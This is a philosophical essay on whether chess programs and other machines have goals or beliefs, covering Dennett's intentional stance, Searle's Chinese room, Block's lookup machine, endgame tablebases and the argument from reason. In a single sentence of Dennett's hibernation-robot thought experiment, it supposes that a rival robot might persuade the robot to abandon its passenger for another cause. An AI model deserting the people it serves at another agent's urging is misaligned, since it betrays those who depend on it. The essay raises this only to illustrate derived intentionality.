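Dennett gave a procedure for intentional prediction. The predictor lists the system's goals, the constraints on it and the information it has, then works out the most rational thing for it to do. In chess, the goals are checkmate and lesser aims such as winning pieces, each with a weight, and the constraints are the rules and the starting position. Dennett uses "rational" to mean only optimally designed relative to those goals.

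The computer's information can include misinformation and facts about its opponent. If it has data showing that its opponent can't see four moves ahead and is too fond of exchanging knights for bishops, its best move may be a trap that would be poor against a stronger player. A predictor who doesn't know the computer has these data will expect a different move. Her prediction may also fail because no single move is best, or because she isn't good enough at chess to find the best one.

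A chess computer's goals are easy to list because the game defines them. Dennett relied on natural selection to identify the goals of living things. Explorers who found creatures completely unlike us on a distant planet could still infer that selection had favoured those that respond appropriately to common dangers and opportunities. Once they identified these dangers and opportunities, they could ascribe corresponding beliefs and desires to the creatures and predict their behaviour. People already reason this way about mice. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, they can predict which way it will go without studying its training.

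Inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour is circular, because each inference assumes the other. A man's standing under a tree suggests that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry, and it shows that he wants to stay dry only if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner and the philosopher W. V. Quine both wanted to keep terms like "belief" and "desire" out of the science of behaviour, Quine partly because of this circularity. Dennett replied that although any single act is ambiguous, a creature's beliefs and desires must in general be the ones it ought to have in its circumstances, so a predictor can start by assuming those.

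He also argued that behaviourists rely on goals without admitting it. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. If it had learned only a sequence of bodily movements, then after the bar was moved an inch further away, it should still take four steps and jab at empty air. Anyone would expect it to take a fifth step, because they credit the mouse with a desire for food and a belief about the bar. McDougall had been impressed by the same adjustment of movements to reach a goal in the amoeba and the wasp, but Dennett treated it as a reason to adopt a method of prediction and drew no conclusion about a non-physical mind.

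Predicting intelligent behaviour in this way doesn't explain it. If we assume that mathematicians are rational, we can predict that nearly all of them will say that seven times five is thirty-five. The same assumption would work equally well for Martians, but it wouldn't explain how either group gets the answer. Dennett compared talk of signals and commands inside a system to a loan of intelligence, because something has to be intelligent enough to read a signal. A theorist repays the loan by replacing that reader with mechanisms that need no intelligence. Saying that a chess program chooses the best move also assumes intelligence that has to be explained. Shannon's design explains it, since the program chooses by adding up piece values and comparing numbers, and a circuit can compare two numbers without understanding chess. Nobody had done the same for a brain in 1971. If somebody did, no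 goal-directed behaviour would be left for an entelechy to explain.

Dennett observed that players successfully treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of what the machines are made of, where they came from or whether they are conscious. He called the decision to do so pragmatic. A player can also refuse to take the intentional stance toward the computer "and accept its checkmates". The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it.

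Dennett still refused to claim that the computer really has beliefs, so McDougall could have accepted the whole paper. He could have agreed that it is useful to treat the machine as if it had purposes and still held that real purposes need a mind. The paper shows only that a purely physical system can be organised so that people predict it best by ascribing goals to it.

### Foreseeing the win without the moves

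An intentional prediction may fail because the machine plays better than the predictor. Anyone who could predict every move of a very strong program could play as well as it does. A weaker player can still predict the outcome, as Yudkowsky (2008) explains in *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines the world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two men apart by their moves. Asked to guess what either will play, he would pick whatever looks best to him, so he would make the same guess for both. He still expects the game to end in the class of positions where Kasparov has won, and a draw or a loss would refute that prediction.

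In Dennett's other example, a friend drives him to the airport in a strange city. Dennett can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he could do so even if the friend lived in another part of town.

This is possible because the driver chooses each turn to reach his destination. If a road is closed, he takes another, like the dog that goes round a chair to its bowl. Kasparov responds to an unexpected reply in the same way. Astronomers predict the planets' positions by calculating forward from one state to the next, and a small error at the start grows over time. With Kasparov, though, one can predict the result correctly while getting nearly every move wrong. These errors also differ from those in the table above, where the machine played worse than the predictor expected. When a strong program departs from a weak player's guess, it has usually found a better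 move, which makes the predicted result more likely.

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball follows an unpredictable path and predictably falls into the hole at the bottom, yet nobody calls gravity intelligent. Another answered that someone who knew the odds of each bounce would know all there was to know about the pinball machine, whereas to predict Kasparov's result one must know that he is trying to win. A complete list of what Kasparov would do in every position would also be enough, but nobody has such a list, and knowing that he is trying to win and is good at it gives much of the same predictive power. Another reply was that gravity doesn't move water uphill a little way so that it can run downhill a long way later, while chess players routinely make that kind of sacrifice.

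A third reader found this unsurprising because, he said, every control system behaves this way. He could set a thermostat to 20 °C and predict the room's temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating would come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He considered the driver and Kasparov further cases. He is right that feedback alone can make an outcome predictable when the steps are not. A simple thermostat reacts to the present temperature and makes no predictions, so being able to predict the outcome does not prove that the system anticipates it.

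The intentional stance also narrows down which moves a player is likely to make. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, estimated that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical chess position are sensible. If there are about thirty legal moves, guessing among the six sensible ones instead of all thirty raises the chance of being right from one in thirty to about one in six, provided the opponent is competent and has no obvious favourite.

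### The queen that came out early

Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program contained no sentence or instruction to that effect.

A simple design shows how this can happen. Suppose an evaluation function adds a tenth of a pawn for every move available to the program's pieces, as Shannon suggested. After each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, White's queen has four moves from its starting square and would have thirteen from h5. Moving it there adds nearly a whole pawn to White's score, so a program that doesn't search far enough ahead to find the moves that chase the queen will bring it out. The programmer wrote a rule about mobility, and the habit of bringing the queen out follows from that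 rule, the layout of the board and the shallow search.

In the intentional stance, "it thinks it should get its queen out early" summarises what several parts of the program do together. The description is true of the program's play in many different games, but no line of the code states it. Someone who looks only for an explicit statement of a goal inside a system could therefore miss a goal that opponents can exploit. The code still matters, because changing the mobility bonus would change the program's habit of bringing its queen out early.

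### Lecterns, Martians and thermostats

In *True Believers* Dennett dropped his caution of 1971 and argued that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Some philosophers compared having a belief to having a virus, which is an internal fact whether or not anyone detects it. Others compared it to having style or talent, which depends on who is judging. Dennett drew on both views, arguing that beliefs are objective but that one can discern them only by adopting the strategy, and confirm them only by how well it works.

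This invites the objection that, on this view, everything has beliefs. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett answered that the strategy adds no predictive power here. We already knew the lectern would do nothing, and made up a belief and a desire to fit. A person playing a chess computer, by contrast, ascribes the aim of winning to it before she knows its move, and she may turn out to be wrong.

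The answer appears to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance. An engineer can predict a thermostat without the intentional stance, so a cleverer being could predict us without it. Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with an objection of this kind, in which Martians can calculate human behaviour particle by particle and so predict, days ahead, what ink marks will record the closing level of the stock market. We would be as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers, which raises the question of whether we would have no beliefs from their point of view.

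Dennett thought the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a broker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, having predicted his exact finger movements. Countless other finger movements, or another person's voice, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this miss what all these events have in common, which is that each is an order for 500 shares.

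He added a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate what happens at every junction along the route, including a slight braking five miles away that prevents a collision. To the Martian, the Earthling's success on so little information would look like magic.

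A Martian could discover the regularity by repeating its calculation with different finger movements or a different route home, and noticing how often the result stayed the same. That would support Dennett, because the regularity would have existed before the Martian looked for it. Philosophers still dispute whether having a belief consists entirely in a regularity of this sort, which Dennett called a real pattern, or whether the regularity is only a sign of the belief.

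Another difficulty is saying what a thermostat's supposed beliefs are about. One might credit it with half a dozen, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but it has no concept of a boiler. Connected to other equipment, the same mechanism could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett therefore suggested that it believes only that something is too *F*, and that it should do *K* to make it less so.

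Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to install the device elsewhere without its detecting the difference. Eventually it would be useful only for keeping a particular room warm, and Dennett thought we should then say that it has beliefs about heat and about that room. He thought the differences between a thermostat and a person were very large but only differences of degree, with no magic moment on the way from one to the other.

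Game-playing programs are closer to the thermostat than their skill suggests. In one game, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, this is noughts and crosses, because the winning triples are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals. A program that plays one game perfectly therefore plays the other perfectly too. The people who connect it to a grid or a list of numbers, not the calculations themselves, determine whether those calculations are about lines or sums. How much this counts against a machine's having goals of its own depends on whether derived intentionality is an inferior kind.

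### Beliefs that nobody ought to have

In both papers, Dennett directs the predictor to ascribe the beliefs that a system ought to have. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) objected that people have plenty of beliefs they ought not to have, and that we describe these without difficulty. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. But a perfectly rational system makes no mistakes in arithmetic, so a predictor who strictly assumes perfect rationality can't explain the error this way.

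Stich's example of Oscar, a safety engineer, shows that the difference between real and ideally rational believers can be serious. Oscar failed to stop an operation that led to an explosion. The data on his desk logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of danger, but nobody could have known about the entailment until a mathematician proved the necessary theorem six months later. We excuse Oscar because he didn't believe the equation. An ideally rational Oscar would have believed it, because an ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

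In *True Believers*, Dennett limited the ideal by requiring only that a system be rational enough to reach the conclusions relevant to its present situation. The predictor then doesn't have to ascribe infinitely many useless beliefs, but this doesn't help with Oscar, because his situation required the equation.

Dennett had already prepared another reply in 1971. He imagined a population of poor chess players whose games contain, on average, three illegal moves that neither side notices. We would say that they play chess and sometimes break its rules, not that they play a different game with an "Official Tolerance Rule" permitting three illegal moves. Similarly, he thought, the errors that people get away with are not part of what belief is. To predict those errors, one has to stop talking about beliefs and use the design stance or the physical stance. In 1981 he added that when someone seems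 to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving himself, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs he has.

The analogy is persuasive about the rules of chess, but less so about prediction. A spectator may whisper that a player will forget the threatened knight once his opponent moves the queen. She is predicting a lapse in terms of what the player has in mind. Stich found that Dennett had considered this case. Dennett called such predictions loose generalisations about human frailty, and expected that anyone who made them rigorous would restate them in terms of design or physics. But the spectator knows nothing about the player's design. By 1981 Dennett also accepted that people use what they have learned about one another to correct their expectations of rational behaviour, but he insisted that all such knowledge rests on a framework of rationality.

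Stich preferred this more relaxed version to the strict one, but he also wanted to drop the framework of ideal rationality. He thought we don't know what it means to say that a creature ought to have a particular belief. On his account, we measure other people against ourselves. When we say someone believes it will rain, we mean they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely that it will rain. Familiar mistakes cause no trouble because we make them too, but very strange ones do because we can't find a similar state of our own. If this is right, whether a chess engine has beliefs depends on how closely its inner states resemble ours, and skilful play alone doesn't show that it has them.

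He also attacked the appeal to evolution. Natural selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill once and afterwards treats everything similar to what it ate as poisonous will be wrong about many foods, but it may do very well where food is plentiful.

Stich's examples show that perfect rationality poorly describes the beliefs we ordinarily ascribe. They are a weaker objection to using the stance for prediction, where an idealisation only needs to be approximately right. Someone using the stance to predict a chess program's moves can lower her estimate of its skill when it blunders, as Dennett recommended.

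One of Stich's arguments does threaten the bolder claim of 1981. Dennett had conceded that discovering that some people were puppets operated remotely by Martians would upset our view of them as believers. But the puppets would behave as before, and the intentional stance would predict their behaviour just as well. Stich pointed out that the discovery could hardly matter if predictable behaviour were all there is to belief.

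### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine designed to make the same difficulty as clear as possible. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length, say an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It converses like an intelligent person for the whole hour, but it only matches strings of letters. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence and that any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. Whether behaviour is intelligent must therefore depend partly on the processing that produces it.

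An observer who took the intentional stance would predict this machine's behavior as successfully as a person's. *True Believers* implies that this success should make the machine a believer, at least for the hour.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build it. If the questioner had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, ten turns would allow 10<sup>30</sup> different sequences of remarks, each needing a stored answer. A human body contains fewer than 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Dennett discussed this kind of rapid growth in 1981, although he wasn't answering Block. He noted that a small increase in what a system has to deal with can make its inner workings many times more complex, yet a brain with a finite number of cells keeps learning new words and theories. He inferred that the brain must use some compact and extendable system of representation, perhaps one resembling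 a language, since nobody had thought of a plausible alternative. He warned that this was a hypothesis about how the brain works, and that the success of the intentional stance doesn't depend on it.

His argument supports using the stance as evidence. If a real system behaves sensibly in an enormous variety of circumstances, it almost certainly isn't using a lookup table, because the table would be too large to fit. But Block was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, so his machine needs only to be possible in principle.

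In one small field, people have built something very like it. A chess *endgame tablebase* is a stored table that covers every position with a given small number of pieces. Complete tables exist for all positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and a program that uses them plays those positions perfectly. Nobody expects a table for the whole game, since Shannon estimated that there are around 10<sup>43</sup> possible positions. For each position it covers, the table gives the result with best play, and usually some measure of how far away that result is. A generating program produces it by working backwards:

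1. It lists every position with the chosen pieces and marks as lost those in which the player to move is already checkmated.
2. It marks a position as won if the player to move has at least one move that leaves the opponent in a lost position.
3. It marks a position as lost if every available move leaves the opponent in a won position.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no new position gets a mark. The remaining positions are draws.

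When a capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, the generating program takes the result from a smaller table it has already completed. During a game, the playing program looks up the positions its legal moves would produce and picks the one with the best result, without searching further.

The practical reply to Block fails for these endgames because the table is small enough to store. A searching program and a table-reading program may play the same moves, and an opponent who took the intentional stance would make the same predictions about both. She couldn't tell from those moves which program worked out its moves during the game.

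But somebody or something had to work out the moves. In *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review, Dennett wrote of Kasparov's chess that "the work has to be done somehow", whatever Kasparov himself might call it. A program that reads moves from a tablebase plays perfectly because another program worked out every position in the table before the game began, including vast numbers that no player will ever reach.

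This makes it hard to credit the programmers, as Block did with his conversation machine. The people who write a generating program supply the rules of chess and a method for working backwards, but not the winning moves, which they often don't know. Dennett (2006) mentions a forced win, discovered by a computer, that takes more than 200 moves without a capture and refuted a long-standing "theorem" about the game. Exhaustive backward analysis produces such results, and the programmers learn them from the table.

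Real tablebases also record the outcomes of positions, which gives a program predictions to act on, as a mere list of recommended moves would not. A program that avoids a possible next position because it reads "Black loses" beside it is acting on a prediction, even though another program did the reasoning behind it. On the working definition, the program that avoids the position anticipates in a thin sense.

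A change in the rules would reveal the difference between the two programs. Suppose stalemate, which is normally a draw, became a win for the player who delivers it. A programmer could change one line in the searching program, and it would start looking for stalemates in its next game. The table-reading program would go on treating newly won positions as draws until someone regenerated its table.

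## Are a machine's goals borrowed from its makers? 1980–2025

If changing one line is enough to make a searching program play for stalemate, the program arguably never had a goal of its own. People built it to win and could just as easily have built it to lose. On this view, its goal is borrowed from its makers, like the meaning of a fuel gauge.

Where a goal came from doesn't settle whose goal it is, though. A girl may take up chess because her father wanted a champion in the family, and within a few years want to win more than he ever did. Breeders selected collies over generations for their readiness to round up sheep, but when a young collie circles a flock, nobody thinks the desire to herd belongs to the breeders. Anyone who says the engine's goal is only borrowed has to identify something the girl and the dog have that the engine lacks.

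### The Chinese room and the chess room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook. The rules identify every symbol by its shape and tell him which symbols to pass out when certain others come in. He doesn't know that the people outside refer to one batch as a story, another as questions about it, and the symbols he returns as answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way. Someone outside would find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

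Searle was attacking the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant after his hamburger arrived burnt, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story didn't include this. In the room, Searle has everything the program could give a computer, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (anything the symbols are about).

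Searle argued that we say an automatic door knows when to open because tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally describe them in the words we use for ourselves. He also dismissed McCarthy's suggestion that thermostats have beliefs. He wrote that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, but admitted he was asserting this without argument.

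In 1999 Searle adapted his Chinese room argument to chess while reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books. A man who doesn't know chess receives symbols that stand for positions, though he doesn't know that they do. He looks them up in a book and passes back other symbols. If the book is good enough he wins, and people outside take him for a strong player, though he understands nothing of chess. Searle thought Deep Blue didn't understand chess either. It could examine 200 million positions a second, but its symbols might as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. He thought Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers. Kurzweil complained in the same publication that he had brought up Deep Blue to compare human and machine approaches to chess, not to show that the machine was more intelligent.

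In 1952 Turing played a game of chess by working through a program's calculations with pencil and paper. The setup resembled a chess room, except that Turing knew how to play. Suppose a clerk who had never seen a chessboard had done the arithmetic instead. She would anticipate nothing, because she would not know that −5 stands for a lost rook. But the move she wrote down would still depend on a value for a reply that nobody had made. If anything anticipated that reply, it would have to be the clerk, the program and the paper together.

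Searle called this the systems reply and answered it by imagining that the man memorises everything. The man then contains the whole system but still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle inferred that the system doesn't understand it either, since it is only a part of him. That inference has a gap, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, such as a heart's weight of about 300 grams.

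Finding the gap doesn't show that the system understands anything. Searle complained that people credit it with understanding only because it gives the right answers, and Block's conversation machine gives good reason to distrust that kind of evidence. Searle added that, by such a lax standard, his stomach would understand things too, since one can describe digestion as processing information.

We can examine the clerk's papers as well as her answers. They contain a tree of positions connected by the rules of chess, whereas nothing in a stomach represents in that way a meal it might receive later. Searle would ask what makes her marks represent positions, apart from the people who read them that way. Giving the program a body wouldn't satisfy him either. Even if some of the symbols came from a robot's camera and others moved its arms, the man inside could still match shapes without knowing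 where the symbols came from or what they did.

### Which powers does a brain have?

Searle thought it obvious that machines can think, because people are machines that think, so his argument was not a defence of the soul. He wrote that "only a machine could think", and that the machine has to be a brain or something with the same causal powers. He regarded intentionality as a biological phenomenon, like photosynthesis or the production of milk. He allowed that Martians might have it with a different chemistry, and thought experiments would have to establish whether they do.

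He turned the charge of dualism against his opponents. Functionalists would have to allow that the same program could run on electronic circuits or on an immaterial soul, so on their view the mind has no essential connection with the brain. He thought they had kept much of the dualism they attacked without noticing it.

In a letter to The New York Review of Books answering a 1990 review, Searle denied ever holding that a computer can't be conscious because it contains transistors instead of neurons. He held that any system that produces consciousness must have whatever powers enable brains to produce it, and he left open which other systems might have those powers.

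In *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, Whitmer tried to specify these powers on Searle's behalf. He suggested that the parts of a system would have to interact electrically much as the parts of a brain do. He imagined surgeons replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each matched to the inputs and outputs of the neuron it replaced. Whitmer expected Searle to agree that the person's beliefs and desires could survive the replacement of every neuron. A program that only recorded the state of each chip as a 0 or a 1 would not preserve them.

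This concedes a good deal to functionalism. The chips preserve how each neuron affects its neighbours and little else about it, and functionalists call such a pattern of effects organisation. Whitmer and the functionalist still disagree about whether the pattern must exist in separate physical parts or could exist in the changing memory of one computer.

Deep Blue isn't a copy of a brain on either view. That would show it has no goals only if copying a brain were the only way to have them, and Searle didn't know enough about how brains produce intentionality to establish that. He said the science was in its infancy. Until someone identifies the powers that produce intentionality, nobody can check whether a chess engine has them, and critics can only point out how little it resembles a brain.

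### Simulated storms and real moves

Searle argued that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. In 1999 he added that a perfect simulation of digestion wouldn't digest a pizza.

A weather model simulates a storm without producing any rain, but it does produce a real forecast, which will turn out right or wrong like any other. This is because rain must consist of water, whereas a prediction can consist of ink, sound or electric charge.

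Chess moves, like predictions, are real even when a computer calculates them. Deep Blue calculated its moves, an engineer made them on the board, and Kasparov lost a real game. The storm comparison therefore works only for things that depend on a particular material or physical effect. It applies to wanting or anticipating only if they are more like rain than like chess moves, and functionalists and their critics disagree about whether they are.

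One possible answer, from Searle's review, is that some facts depend on how people treat things. A banknote has its chemical properties whatever anyone thinks, but it is money only because people treat it as money. Searle said the same of marriages and football games, and described Deep Blue as going through electrical processes that we can *interpret* as beating the world champion. On this view, the machine contributes only the electrical processes, and a calculated move is a chess move because we count it as one.

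He is right that chess depends on convention, but this applies equally to Kasparov. When Kasparov pushes a piece of carved wood across a board, it counts as a chess move only because people share the rules, and nobody infers that his wish to win came from them. So the fact that chess moves depend on convention doesn't settle whose goals lie behind them.

Some insulin pumps use sensor readings to predict a patient's blood sugar half an hour ahead, and stop delivering insulin if the predicted level is too low. The prediction is a calculation, but the sugar in the patient's blood doesn't depend on conventions or on anyone's interpretation. The pump meets the working definition of anticipation. Searle could still say that its numbers aren't about blood sugar *to the pump*, since a man inside it doing the calculations wouldn't know what they measured. Answering him requires an account of what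 makes any state, in a pump or a brain, about one thing rather than another.

### Deep Blue and the argument from reason

For Searle, a brain is physical and sufficient. The philosophers William Hasker and Victor Reppert disagree with the second part. They defend versions of what philosophers call the argument from reason, which became widely known through *Miracles* (1947) by the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis. Its target is naturalism, the view that there are only natural causes. Oppy (2022), in *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*, gives a version that follows Reppert, roughly as follows:

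1. If non-rational causes fully explain a belief, then nobody has rationally inferred it.
2. If naturalism is true, non-rational causes can fully explain every belief.
3. We have good reason to accept naturalism only if we can rationally infer it from good evidence.
4. So there can be no good reason to accept naturalism.

*The computer objection* (2007), a post on Reppert's blog, addresses the objection that computers are physical and seem to reason. It argues that physical causes were not solely responsible for Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, because people such as the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had deliberately made the computer's physical workings fit the logic of chess. It quotes Hasker's comparison of a computer with a television set, which nobody considers an independent source of news. It then describes two computers that appear by magic in the Gobi desert, in a world without chess,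 and go through the same states as two chess programs did in an earlier game. The post argues that these computers would not be playing chess, because there would be no people to supply the context.

The post says that physical causes alone didn't beat Kasparov *unless* the programmers are wholly physical, and that assuming they are would beg the question. It doesn't assume that they are non-physical. This is a fair defence, because someone who cites Deep Blue to prove that reason is physical can't take for granted that Benjamin's reason was. Internet Infidels' *Causes and Reasons* (2024), a naturalist critique of the argument, accepts the point and calls the appeal to computers superfluous for anyone who is already a naturalist. But Deep Blue's victory isn't evidence that reason is non-physical either, since Reppert could draw that conclusion only by assuming that the programmers' minds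 were non-physical.

Each of Deep Blue's states during a search followed physically from the one before, and the result still depended on which moves were good. A process can therefore have a complete physical explanation and still follow the logic of its subject. Benjamin's work explains why the machine had its particular circuits and program, but his reasoning did not intervene between one calculation and the next. Reppert can reply that the machine had no insight into what it was doing, or that only a mind could have arranged matter in this way. The second reply shifts the argument to the origin of reasoning mechanisms, for which natural selection is a rival explanation.

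The television comparison is weak too. A television shows what a broadcaster sends, so the comparison fits the opening moves that grandmasters had stored in Deep Blue's memory, but not a move that the machine found by searching and that nobody on the team had foreseen.

Oppy, who doesn't discuss computers, accepts the first premise and rejects the second. As an identity theorist, he holds that beliefs are neural states and inferences are neural processes. Suppose a juror decides that a witness is lying because the witness's two statements contradict each other. Her earlier beliefs and her noticing the contradiction cause the new belief. These causes are both neural and rational, so the new belief does not have a non-rational cause. Anyone who insists that anything neural must be non-rational is assuming that the identity theory is false.

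Hasker's own argument starts from the claim that human beings consciously know a great deal about the world. He thinks this must have an explanation and that naturalism can't provide one. On his understanding of naturalism, mental events have no effects, so natural selection can't favour accurate ones. A naturalist would have to suppose that the brain events that help us survive just happen to come with accurate thoughts. Oppy replies that if mental events are neural events, then they have effects, and there is no coincidence to explain. Nobody wonders why lightning accompanies a certain electrical discharge, because the lightning *is* the discharge. Frogs catch flies partly because their neural states represent their surroundings accurately enough, and Oppy thinks a baseball player's catch is not very different.

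Taliaferro (2025), in *The Argument from Reason Revisited*, defends a version of the argument from reason that he finds in Plato's *Phaedo*. Socrates is sitting in prison because the Athenians condemned him and he judged it best to stay. A description of how his sinews bend his legs leaves out this real reason. Taliaferro thinks our own experience shows that we do and say things for reasons. If someone says that 6 is the smallest number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, she says so because she grasps that 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and an explanation that leaves out her reasoning is incomplete.

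Most naturalists could accept all that. The disagreement is over whether her grasping the sum could be a brain process. Taliaferro argues that it couldn't, because one might know everything about a person's brain and body without knowing her thoughts, and identical things must share all their properties. Arguments of this form are risky, because someone can know that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without knowing that Samuel Clemens did, although they were the same man. Taliaferro anticipates this objection and answers that investigation can uncover such identities, as when somebody follows a masked robber until he takes off the mask, whereas no search of a brain would reveal thinking. But an engineer could measure every voltage in a chess computer without knowing that it was examining a rook sacrifice, until she worked out how it encodes positions. What a search reveals therefore depends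 partly on what the searcher can interpret. This reply works for the content of thoughts, but less well for what it is like to have them.

His other objection is that if the physical world is causally closed, only physical properties have effects, and the content of a thought has none. Oppy's position is different, because he holds that all causes are natural, including those studied in biology and psychology, and explicitly rejects reductive physicalism. The chess program suggests a reply even for a stricter physicalist. The −5 that led the program to reject move A existed in its memory as a pattern of charge. A player who mentions the score and an engineer who mentions the charge are not naming competing causes, because in that machine nobody could change one without changing the other.

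Van Dyk (2020), in *Microphysicalism and Rationality*, was sympathetic to the argument but found its best-known versions, those of Hasker and Reppert, at best incomplete. He defended a narrower version, aimed at the view that facts about the smallest physical things determine all other facts. For an inference to justify a belief, he argued, the logical relations between propositions must help cause the belief, and he thought such relations had no place in a world run entirely from the bottom up. A chess program is a useful comparison. Its states push electrons and stand in relations that match the rules of chess, even though the fact that a certain reply leads to mate doesn't itself push any electrons.

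### A vending machine in Panama

That answer relies on states standing for things, which Searle and Reppert say no machine can achieve by itself. The Internet Infidels critique gives an example of one thing carrying information about another without a designer. When birds fly over a desert, their shadows move across the sand in the same direction and at the same speed. But an account of aboutness has to explain how a state can be wrong, and a shadow can't be wrong. If a toy kite passes over, the sand shows the shadow of a kite, whereas a person who glances up may wrongly believe she has seen a bird.

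Dennett illustrated the problem with a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine enters a state he called Q and releases a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into state Q. We call that an error only because the machine's owners want quarters.

Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panamanian quarter-balboas on the same metal blanks as quarters, and ordinary vending machines couldn't tell the two coins apart. If someone ships the machine to Panama, its mechanism is unchanged and it enters the same physical state as before, but a balboa is now the right coin and a quarter counts as a slug. Dennett said that whether the machine is right to accept its first balboa depends on why it is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect balboas, it is right from the first coin. If it arrived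 by mistake, accepting the first coin means nothing in particular, and there is no deeper fact about what it means.

Searle could agree with all of this, since it is about an artefact. So could Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who thought that a person's thoughts have definite meanings whether or not anyone can discover them. Dennett's controversial claim was that people are in the same position as the machine. He supported it with a second story.

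You want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. A fixed shelter isn't safe, because somebody may decide to build a motorway through it, so you design a giant robot to carry the capsule. It has to find energy and notice dangers early enough to avoid them. Other people have had the same idea, so it must also compete or ally with their robots. You will be unconscious for four centuries, so it must make its own plans, some of which may take a hundred years or go badly wrong. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon you for a different cause.

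If artefacts have only derived intentionality, this planning is only as-if planning. Dennett pointed out that biologists describe us in much the same way. In 1976, Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines that natural selection has built in ways that preserve their genes. We can ignore that purpose and adopt others, but so can the robot. If the robot's goals are derived because it exists for the sake of its passenger, ours are derived because we exist for the sake of our genes, which can't think at all.

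The parallel isn't exact, because the robot's designer had intentions and natural selection, as Dennett himself stressed, has none. Selection therefore has no meanings to pass on to us, and one could say that this makes our intentionality original. The story does establish that being built for someone else's benefit doesn't rule out having goals, as the collie already suggested, but it doesn't establish that the robot has any. Searle had discussed a robot that behaves exactly like a person, and agreed that we would credit it with a mind until we learned that a formal program was running it. He would then regard it as an ingenious dummy, unlike a dog, whose brain is made of similar stuff to ours.

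When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, we can say that its eye wrongly signalled a fly, or that it correctly signalled a small dark moving thing. Dennett holds that if the frog's design history supports both readings equally well, neither is the true one. He accepts the same result for human thoughts, which Fodor and Searle reject.

### Selection and learning

Ruth Millikan, a philosopher whose work Dennett drew on, gave natural selection a more exact role. On her account, the *proper function* of a biological trait is whatever earlier copies of it did that explains why organisms kept reproducing it. Hearts pump blood and thump, but earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping. Pumping is therefore what hearts are for, and a heart that can't pump is defective even if it thumps. Similarly, the frog's signal helped the frog's ancestors when there was food in front of them. A pellet isn't food,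 so the frog has made a mistake.

This way of reading a signal can be informative. Many animals, including fish, have nerve cells that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg asked what in nature has this symmetry. An animal does when it is facing you, but plants and landscapes mostly don't. The cells may therefore serve to warn a fish that something is looking at it.

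On Millikan's account, artefacts have functions too, which come from their makers' intentions. Her account also supports Reppert's conclusion about the Gobi desert. Computers that appeared there by chance would have no history, so nothing in them would have the function of representing a chess position. Her argument doesn't appeal to anything non-physical, but it also implies that a man who appeared by chance and matched Kasparov atom for atom would play brilliantly and, at first, have no thoughts about chess. Millikan accepts this consequence, which many philosophers find incredible.

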